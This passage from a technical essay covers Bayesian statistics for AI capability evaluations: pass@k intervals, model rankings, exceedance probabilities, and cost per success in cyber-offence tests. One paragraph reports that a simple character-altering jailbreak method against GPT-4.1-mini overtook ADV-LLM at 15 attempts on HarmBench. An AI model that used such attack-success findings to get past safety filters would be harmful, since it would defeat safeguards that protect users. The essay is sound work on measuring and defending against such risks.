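For a single task, converting the endpoints of an interval for p to pass@k does not change its coverage. Pass@k rises with p, so the true pass@k lies between the converted endpoints whenever the true p lies between the original ones. The percentages in the table therefore also apply to pass@10 and pass@100. This does not work for a benchmark, because its average p does not determine its pass@k.

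In the running example, converting the Clopper–Pearson interval for p (0.3% to 44.5%) gives 2.5% to 99.7% for pass@10, compared with 20.6% to 99.5% from the flat prior. The upper ends nearly agree, but the flat prior's lower end is about eight times as high.

The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the value of p at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of successes is 2.5%. Here the observed number is one success in ten attempts, and the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is pass@10, so the lower end for pass@10 is exactly 2.5%.

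After c successes in n attempts, both ends of the flat-prior interval come from Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1). According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the Clopper–Pearson interval takes its lower end from Beta(c, n − c + 1) and its upper end from Beta(c + 1, n − c). Its lower end therefore comes from a distribution with one fewer success than the flat-prior posterior, and its upper end from one with one fewer failure. Removing a success matters much more when there was only one. With one success in ten attempts, it changes Beta(2, 10) to Beta(1, 10), which peaks at zero.

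Under the flat prior, the probability that pass@10 is below 2.5% is about 1 in 3,000. That probability depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near zero, puts the lower end of the interval at about 10%.

Clopper–Pearson suits a regulator or a company that wants a coverage guarantee for every possible p and does not want to argue about priors, but its interval is wider. A team that needs a probability for a forecast has to use a prior. In this example, the choice between Clopper–Pearson and a Bayesian interval hardly affects a safety team worried about the upper end, but it matters more to a customer who wants to know how low the chance of success in ten attempts might be.

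### A Bayesian ranking of models

Hariri and colleagues (*Don't Pass@k*, ICLR 2026) recommend replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates of a model's underlying success rate. They argue that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when there are few attempts.

Their statistical model allows for several grades, such as wrong, partly right and right. The prior for the grade probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. As with the Beta distribution, updating it means adding counts. With a flat prior, G grades and n attempts, a grade that occurred m times has an estimated probability of (m + 1)/(n + G). The evaluator decides how many points each grade is worth, and a model's score is its expected points, averaged over the questions.

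With only success and failure, the estimate for one question is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Averaging over all the questions gives

score = (n × average accuracy + 1) / (n + 2).

If every model has the same n, this formula adjusts all their scores by the same rule and leaves their order unchanged. Hariri and colleagues prove the same result for any number of grades. With a flat prior, their ranking therefore matches the ranking by average accuracy, and the Bayesian calculation adds only a measure of uncertainty.

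The two rankings can differ if the models have different numbers of attempts. A model with 9 successes in 10 attempts at one question has a higher observed rate than one with 85 in 100, but a lower Bayesian estimate (83.3% compared with 84.3%).

To see how many attempts a stable ranking needs, the researchers ran 11 models on four mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025). Each competition had 30 questions, and each model made 80 attempts at every question. The researchers used the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts as the reference. They then resampled the attempts 100,000 times and recorded how many attempts each method needed before its ranking matched the reference and stopped changing.

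On HMMT, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44.2 attempts per question on average, compared with 69.5 for the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. On BrUMO, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking often had not settled after 80 attempts. With 20 models instead of 11, it had not settled in the worst cases for any of the four competitions.

A simulation with biased coins in place of models shows how many attempts it can take to rank two similar models reliably. Two of the simulated models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts at each of 30 questions, or 2,400 attempts per model, the Bayesian ranking put them in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per question.

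### What the reference ranking measures

Average accuracy estimates pass@1, so the experiment measured how quickly each method recovers the pass@1 ranking. Pass@8 is at a disadvantage in this test because its estimates are noisier when there are few attempts and because the true pass@8 ranking may differ from the pass@1 ranking. Only the noise is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know what happens with eight attempts.

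A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), gives evidence of this difference. They compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models, and acknowledge that rankings have no universal gold standard and that different methods may disagree even with unlimited data.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On HMMT, the rankings by pass@2 and by average accuracy both used all 80 attempts and had a τ of 0.937, so they disagreed on about six of the 190 pairs. More attempts would not necessarily remove such disagreements, because pass@2 gives more credit than average accuracy does for occasionally solving a wide range of tasks.

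A fairer test of pass@8 would compare rankings against a pass@8 ranking computed from a very large number of attempts. Average accuracy might still do well in that test when n is small, since it is less noisy and may rank models in mostly the same order. That would be a good reason to use it as a stand-in for pass@8, even though it is a different quantity.

The follow-up also tested a prior based on real data. For each question, the researchers generated one answer at temperature 0 and counted it as an earlier result. With only one ordinary attempt per question, this prior gave the best agreement with the reference on three of the four competitions. But when they combined all four, the average τ was 0.79 with this prior and 0.87 with the flat one. The temperature-0 answers made the rankings less variable but biased them when a model performed differently at its normal temperature.

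### When the leader changes with k

On a single task, the model with the higher p also has the higher pass@k for every k. On a benchmark, the ranking can change with k because models can spread their successes over the tasks differently. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance on every task. The first leads 60% to 50% at pass@1, but the second leads 75% to 60% at pass@2.

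Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods for attacking GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts. They tested the methods on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Augmentation, which makes simple changes to a request's text, such as altering individual characters, had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM with one attempt but overtook it at 15 attempts. A safety team that looked only at ASR@1 would have misjudged which method was more dangerous in the hands of a persistent attacker.

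A lead can also fade without reversing. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the gain from extra reinforcement learning had faded by pass@5. They say that pass@1, pass@k and pass^k measure different things, so none of them can replace the others.

Other studies of reinforcement learning disagree about what happens at large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training questions, while pass@256 steadily fell. With enough attempts, the original model did better than the trained one. But *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its trained 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10% ahead of the model it started from at every k tested, from 1 to 1,024, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. So whether the ranking changes with k has to be checked for each pair of models.

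An evaluator who cares about retries can keep the Bayesian method and rank models by their posterior mean for pass@k. The proof that the flat prior leaves the ranking unchanged does not extend to this case. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at two tasks. One model succeeds once on each task, and the other succeeds every time on one task and never on the other. The unbiased estimates of pass@10 are 100% and 50%. With the flat prior, both models get 74%, because the task with ten failures still has an estimated 48% chance of a success in the next ten attempts. A prior that gives more weight to impossible tasks would put the first model ahead.

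### Is there a winner if the intervals overlap?

Hariri and colleagues propose not declaring a winner on a leaderboard when two models' credible intervals overlap. This rule prevents people from reading too much into small gaps, but it is much stricter than the 95% label suggests.

Suppose the two scores have independent, roughly normal posteriors with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂). The standard deviation of the difference is √(s₁² + s₂²), so a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²). *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) points out that the square root is never larger than s₁ + s₂. The difference is therefore significant whenever the two intervals don't overlap, but it can also be significant when they do.

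If the two standard deviations are equal and the intervals just touch, the probability that the higher-scoring model is really better is already 99.7%. The rule would treat this case the same as one where the probability is 55%.

The alternative is to directly estimate the probability that model A is better than model B. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends drawing a value of p from each model's posterior, recording which is higher, and repeating this many times. The estimate is the share of draws in which model A's value is higher.

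For example, the newer version of Claude Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10. With flat priors, the intervals for p are 31% to 83% and 11% to 61%. These overlap a great deal, but the probability that the newer version has the higher p is 90%. The flat priors treat the two versions as unrelated. A prior that gave more weight to similar values of p would bring the probability closer to 50%.

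Because this is a single task, the probability that the newer version is better is also 90% for pass@10, but its advantage is probably much smaller. The posterior mean of p is 58% for the newer version and 33% for the older one, while the posterior means for pass@10 are 99.7% and 94.5%. Someone who plans to make ten attempts could be fairly sure that the newer version is better and still gain little from switching.

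For a benchmark, the evaluator converts each task's draw to pass@k and averages over the tasks before comparing the models. The result can depend on k, so the same model might have a 95% probability of being better at pass@1 and a 40% probability at pass@20.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

Separate intervals also ignore that two models usually face the same tasks. A set of unusually hard tasks lowers both scores, which widens each model's interval but affects the gap between the scores less. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of this case, their Bayesian method for paired results had the most reliable coverage for the difference on small tests, while the coverage of methods based on the normal approximation fell well short.

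*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares Gemini and Grok on 546 patient descriptions. Their confidence intervals overlap, but Gemini alone was right on 17 descriptions and Grok alone on 6 (p = 0.035). With a flat prior on the share of these 23 descriptions that Gemini got right, the posterior probability that Gemini is better is 98.9%.

Milletarì and Kundu's results show that the overlap rule can miss a clear improvement. On 98 retail tasks, the separate 95% intervals for the average success rate are 56% to 72% before the extra training and 60% to 76% after it, so there would be no winner under the rule. But the estimated gap was 3.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

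That small standard error is about what chance variation in the 20 attempts per task would produce by itself, so it applies only to these 98 tasks. Counting the tasks that improved or worsened is more useful for drawing conclusions about similar tasks. The success rate rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 16 would happen less than once in 2,000 times.

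### Many models at once

The overlap rule has one advantage, which is that it produces fewer false positives on a long leaderboard. Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, about 19 pairs would still reach a 95% posterior probability that one model was better than the other, assuming flat priors and roughly normal posteriors. Only about one pair would have intervals that don't overlap, assuming the posteriors also had equal standard deviations.

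Evaluators can allow for many comparisons more directly. The medical study adjusted its p-values because it compared four pairs of models, and the p-value for Gemini and Grok rose from 0.035 to 0.104. A Bayesian evaluator can instead use a hierarchical model of the AI models' abilities, which shrinks the estimates toward their average and makes a lead that came from luck less convincing.

Hariri and colleagues rank models using a less strict test than their own rule. They sort the models by score and divide the difference between each pair of neighbours by its standard deviation. Neighbours share a rank if the result is below 1.645, the value that corresponds to a 95% probability that their order is right.

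This can give clearly different models the same rank, because the test compares only neighbours. On AIME 2025, five models shared fifth place. Each was too close to the next to separate, but the gap between the top and bottom of the group could still be large enough for the test to separate them. A table of the probability that each model is better than each of the others would avoid this, although 20 models would need 190 entries.

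## How should the result be summarised for a decision-maker?

A posterior for pass@k contains more information than most readers need. A customer planning ten attempts and a regulator applying a limit need different numbers. The table gives the most useful numbers for the running example of one success in ten attempts, with a flat prior.

| What the reader has to decide | Summary to give | Running example |
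|---|---|---|
| Does the ability exist at all? | One verified success | Yes |
| What should one user with ten attempts expect? | Predictive probability | 74% |
| Is pass@10 above a limit of 50%? | Exceedance probability | 83% |
| Can we rule the ability out? | 95% upper bound on pass@10 | 98.9%, so no |

One success shows that a model has an ability, provided someone has checked that the success is genuine. Some evaluators require more than one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as solvable by a model only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, which excludes lucky one-offs. That suits the paper's purpose of comparing generations of models, but it would be a poor rule for a safety test. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would meet this standard only 8% of the time, yet it has a 65%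 chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

An upper bound is mostly useful after a record with no successes, where it limits how capable the model could be.

### The probability of exceeding a limit

Some industries set numerical limits on risk. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite this rule in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and want similar limits for AI. They express risks in a form that could be compared with such limits, such as the probability that yearly damage from cyberattacks exceeds a stated sum.

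The exceedance probability does the same for pass@k. It is the posterior probability that pass@k is above a threshold t. Since pass@k rises with p, it is above t whenever p is above

x = 1 − (1 − t)^(1/k).

The exceedance probability is therefore the area under the posterior for p to the right of x, which any statistics package can calculate. In the running example the posterior density is 110 × p × (1 − p)^9, and integrating it from x to 1 gives

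(1 − x)^10 × (1 + 10x).

For a threshold of 50% at k = 10, x is 1 − 0.5^0.1, or about 0.067. The first factor is then 0.5 and the second is 1.67, so the exceedance probability is 83%. For a threshold of 90%, the exceedance probability is 31%.

The 83% is easy to confuse with the 74% in the table. The 74% is the predictive probability, which is the chance that the next ten attempts include at least one success. The 83% is the exceedance probability, which is the chance that the model's true pass@10 is above a given limit. If an evaluator knew that pass@10 was 51%, the exceedance probability for a 50% limit would be 100%, but there would still be a 49% chance that the next ten attempts all failed.

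### How many attempts could a real user afford?

It is better to set k to the number of attempts the person in question could make, which is roughly their budget divided by the cost of an attempt. Evaluators often instead use a round number or the number of attempts they happened to run.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at one of its cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. It gives a cost of nearly $100 for attempts at some of Irregular's harder challenges. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore make about a hundred attempts at an average AISI task or about ten at one of these harder challenges.

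Attackers may get only a few attempts even when they can afford more. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* distinguishes attackers who try many systems and lose little when they fail from those who go after one well-defended target. In the second case, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the route, so k might be 1 or 2. In the running example, the predictive probability of at least one success is 17% for one attempt and 29% for two.

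Readers have different budgets, so a curve of the result against k is more useful than the result at a single k. The table gives several points on that curve for the running example, at $10 an attempt.

| Budget | k | Predictive probability | Probability that pass@k is above 50% | Probability that pass@k is above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 17% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| $50 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 5% |
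| $100 | 10 | 74% | 83% | 31% |
| $200 | 20 | 88% | 95% | 66% |
| $500 | 50 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| $1,000 | 100 | 99% | 99.7% | 98% |

The rows for k above 10 are forecasts beyond the number of attempts run, so they depend more on the prior. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of such a curve matter, because the high-spending end shows what a well-resourced group could do and the low-spending end shows what almost anyone could do. The right k also changes over time. If the price of an attempt falls from $100 to $10, a $1,000 budget buys a hundred attempts instead of ten.

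A token budget can also be used for fewer, longer attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would all have failed, though they would have used as many tokens as one attempt of 30 million.

On other tasks, splitting the budget may be better. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If those were success rates on a single task, 25 independent short attempts would use as many tokens as one long one and have a 72% chance of at least one success. A report that shows a curve over k therefore needs to give the token limit for each attempt, and ideally would show curves for several limits.

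### Several users who share one unknown p

Suppose five people each make ten attempts at the task in the running example, with the same model and set-up. Each person has a 26% chance of failing all ten. Multiplying the five failure chances gives 0.12%, which suggests a 99.9% chance that at least one person succeeds.

This is wrong because all five face the same unknown p. If the first user fails ten times, p is probably low, and the others are then more likely to fail too. The five users together make 50 attempts, so the correct calculation uses k = 50:

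1 − 110 / (60 × 61) = 0.97.

The chance that nobody succeeds is 1 in 33 according to the correct calculation and 1 in 811 according to the wrong one, a difference that is easy to miss when the answers are given as 97% and 99.9%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. It suggests a scale that counts the "nines" in a success rate, on which 99.9% scores 3 and 97% scores 1.5.

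Sharing p also raises the chance that all five users get at least one success to 39%, compared with 22% if their results were independent. The expected number of successful users is 3.7 in both cases.

Risk models often need this calculation. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes in a year, then combine these with the other parts of the risk by simulation. If all the attackers use the same model in the same way, each run of the simulation should draw one value of p and use it for all of them. Drawing a new p for each attacker would repeat the mistake above. If the attackers use different prompts and tools, their values of p will differ but probably still be related, so the chance that at least one succeeds will usually be between the results of these two methods.

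### Expected cost per success

The main alternative to pass@k is the expected cost per success, which Irregular proposed reporting in December 2025. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, so it doesn't require choosing k. In one of Irregular's cyber challenges, each attempt cost $3.81 and a model succeeded in 1.7% of them, so a success cost $224 on average. Irregular argues that a 1.7% success rate sounds reassuring, but that many attackers could afford $224.

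Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, had already defined the same quantity as the cost of an attempt divided by p. If m is the expected number of attempts needed for a success, then m = 1 + (1 − p) × m, because the first attempt is always made and, if it fails, an expected m more are needed. Solving this gives m = 1/p.

The average cost of a success can mislead someone with a fixed budget. If p is exactly 1.7%, that average is $224, but an attacker who spends this much makes about 59 attempts and has only a 64% chance of success. Reaching a 95% chance takes 175 attempts, or about $670.

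The cost per success is also very uncertain when there are few successes. In another of Irregular's challenges, each attempt cost $40.18, the success rate was 4.16% and the cost per success was $965. One success in 24 attempts would produce these figures. If that is what happened, a flat prior gives a 95% interval for p from 1.0% to 20%, so the expected cost per success could be from about $200 to $4,100.

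To find the posterior mean number of attempts, we average 1/p over the posterior. Dividing the Beta curve by p reduces its first exponent by one, so the average is a ratio of beta functions, as it was for pass@k:

expected attempts to the first success = B(α − 1, β) / B(α, β) = (α + β − 1) / (α − 1), if α is above 1.

In the running example, the expected number of attempts needed for a success is 11/1, or 11. At $10 each, the expected cost of a success is $110. Dividing 1 by the posterior mean of p would give only 6 attempts, which is too low because 1/p rises steeply as p approaches zero. Values of p below 5% have only a 10% posterior probability, but they contribute 40% of the expected number of attempts.

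The median number of attempts is 5, much lower than the mean of 11. The mean also depends heavily on the prior. It rises to 20 with either the Jeffreys prior or a prior that is flat for pass@10.

If no attempt has succeeded, the flat prior leaves α at 1, and the mean of 1/p is infinite however many attempts failed, because the posterior puts so much probability near p = 0. Erol and colleagues treat an infinite cost as a sign that the model cannot do the task, which is right if p is zero. But a model with a p of 1% has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, and its true cost per success is only a hundred times the cost of an attempt.

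For unsolved tasks, Irregular advises evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, including any money spent on tools or human help. It contrasts a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. Evaluators can also report a lower bound on the expected cost per success and the probability of at least one success in an affordable number of further attempts. After ten failures at $10 each, they could report that they had spent $100 without a success, that the expected cost per success is above $42 with 95% probability, and that ten more attempts have a 48% chance of producing at least one success. The $42 and 48% figures depend on the flat prior.

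The cost per success also depends on the token limit for each attempt. AISI and Irregular found that as the limit rises, the cost falls at first, because attempts that were close to success get time to finish. The cost then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests testing several limits to find the one with the lowest cost per success.

Irregular now uses cost per success to compare models. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of Irregular's long hacking tasks than GPT-5.4 did, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. McFadyen and colleagues note that such comparisons can hide a gain in efficiency if the newer model solves harder tasks, because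 those may take more tokens. They therefore also compared models on the tasks that every model could solve.

Expected cost is a suitable summary for attackers who can keep trying and are limited mainly by money. Irregular presents it as an addition to the success rate, and says that the success rate matters more when a failed attempt has serious consequences. It also recommends reporting token counts along with dollar costs, because prices change.

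### A decision with unequal costs

Suppose the task in the running example is a cyberattack, and a company must decide whether to add a safeguard before releasing the model. Its policy treats the model as dangerous if pass@10 is above 90%. Releasing a dangerous model without the safeguard would cost $10 million, and adding the safeguard unnecessarily would cost $1 million in lost business.

Let q be the exceedance probability. The expected loss is q × $10 million without the safeguard and (1 − q) × $1 million with it. The company should add the safeguard if the first loss is larger, which happens when q is above 1/11, or 9%. In general, the cut-off is

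cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger).

In the running example, q is 31%. The expected loss is $3.1 million without the safeguard and $0.7 million with it, so the company should add the safeguard. A team that compared a point estimate with the 90% limit could easily have decided not to.

| Summary of pass@10 | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 100% | Add the safeguard, whatever the costs |
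| Posterior mean | 74% | Release without it |
| Plug-in estimate | 65% | Release without it |
| Exceedance probability for 90% | 31% | Add it if a missed danger costs over 2.3 times as much as a false alarm |

The unbiased estimate leads to the right decision here only by luck, because it would lead to the same decision even if a false alarm were the worse mistake.

The exceedance probability is the right summary because the loss in this example depends on whether the model exceeds the limit. If the loss came from an actual attack, the company would need the predictive probability. Suppose a success within ten attempts would cost $1 million and a $700,000 safeguard would prevent it. The predictive probability of 74% gives an expected loss of $740,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. With the plug-in estimate of 65%, the expected loss would be $650,000 and the safeguard would not seem worth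 buying.

The prior can change the decision too. With the Jeffreys prior, q is 21% and the company should still add the safeguard, but with the prior that is flat for pass@10, q is 6%, below the cut-off.

Ten more attempts would probably settle this disagreement. Both the flat prior for p and the prior that is flat for pass@10 would put q below 9% if none succeeded, and above 9% if two or more did. They would fall on different sides of 9% only if exactly one succeeded, and the chance of that is about 30% under either prior. At $10 an attempt, the test would cost $100, far less than a mistake costing millions.

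### How officials and the public read uncertain numbers

A correct summary is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied officials, aid workers and researchers at development-bank workshops. Participants gave their expectations for an aid programme as a probability distribution, saw new results with wider or narrower confidence intervals, and gave their expectations again.

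Participants in the three groups paid too little attention to the width of the intervals and changed their minds more for good news than for bad. They were also overconfident, with 95% ranges 31% narrower than a correct Bayesian calculation would have given. The biases were similar across the groups, so research training didn't prevent them.

Study participants responded better to a result's precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. This is a good reason to write "1 success in 10 attempts" beside any interval for pass@k.

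Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people distrust a number, using four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range lowered trust in the figure only slightly. Saying in words that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" lowered trust much more, and the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how uncertain the number seemed. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw a story about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers also shown the range 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure was less certain but trusted it about as much.

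The same researchers found that halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. A reader might therefore react to "21% to 99.5%" much as they would to "70% to 78%". Anyone reporting on ten attempts should say outright that ten is too few for a precise estimate.

Other evidence on trust is more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, cites studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people shown a range for a forecast of COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people shown a single number did. That forecast may be closer to pass@k than an unemployment rate is, because it predicted something dangerous.

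National security officials have long debated whether to express probabilities as numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with people who work in the field. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. This favours giving officials a calculated probability over giving them raw counts and asking them to judge. Training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

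Some organisations use a fixed set of verbal terms, such as "likely", and officially define each one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built word lists from evidence about how people understand the terms. Readers understood these lists better than those of the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. If a report has to use words, it can put the number beside them.

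Another option is to write "74 in 100" instead of "74%", but van der Bles and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

The summary should also state the type of interval, because people often mistake a confidence interval for a credible interval, as *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* describes.

### When a simple score is enough

A single score is easy to remember and compare, and it doesn't require a prior that people could dispute. METR considers a raw score sufficient when spending more would barely change it. A model that almost always succeeds is one such case. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the UK's hardest cyber range. With a flat prior, this result gives a 97.5% probability that pass@10 is above 99.9999%, so reporting it as 100% omits nothing important.

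Cost is another argument for simplicity. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 attempts for one public agent leaderboard cost $40,000. Running each one ten times would have cost about $400,000. An evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more from new tasks than from repeated attempts at old ones.

These are good reasons to limit the number of attempts, but not to hide the results of those already run. Publishing n and c takes almost no effort, and the posterior takes less than a second to compute. The argument for a simple score is also weakest when the score is least reliable, such as when a decision about one dangerous ability depends on only one or a few tasks.

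A reasonable compromise is to put a simple score in the headline and the counts and interval directly below it. For a single task, the predictive probability is a better headline score than the unbiased estimate when n is close to k.

### A model report and a checklist

For the running example, a conventional report might consist of one line:

> Pass@10 = 100%.

A fuller report takes one paragraph:

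> The model succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts at this task, and an expert confirmed that the success was genuine. Every attempt used the same model version, prompt, tools and grader, started in a fresh environment and had a limit of 50 million tokens. A user who makes ten more attempts with this set-up has about a 74% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true chance has a 95% probability of being between 21% and 99.5%, and an 83% probability of being above 50%. These figures assume that every per-attempt success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test. Two other reasonable starting assumptions lower the 74% to 65% and 56%. The estimate does not cover longer series of attempts, other prompts or better tools.

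Anyone writing or reading such a report can check that it includes:

1. The number of attempts (n) and successes (c) for each task, and how the evaluators counted any interrupted runs.
2. The number of attempts the result is about (k), and whose budget or situation it represents.
3. The set-up, including the model version, prompt, tools, token limit and grader.
4. The prior, and whether the evaluators chose it before seeing the results.
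5. An interval, with its type and level, or a one-sided upper bound if no attempt succeeded.
6. The result under at least one other reasonable prior.
7. Whether the result is a direct estimate (k no larger than n) or a forecast (k larger than n). A forecast also needs the name of the statistical model behind it and a record of how well that model predicted results it had not seen.
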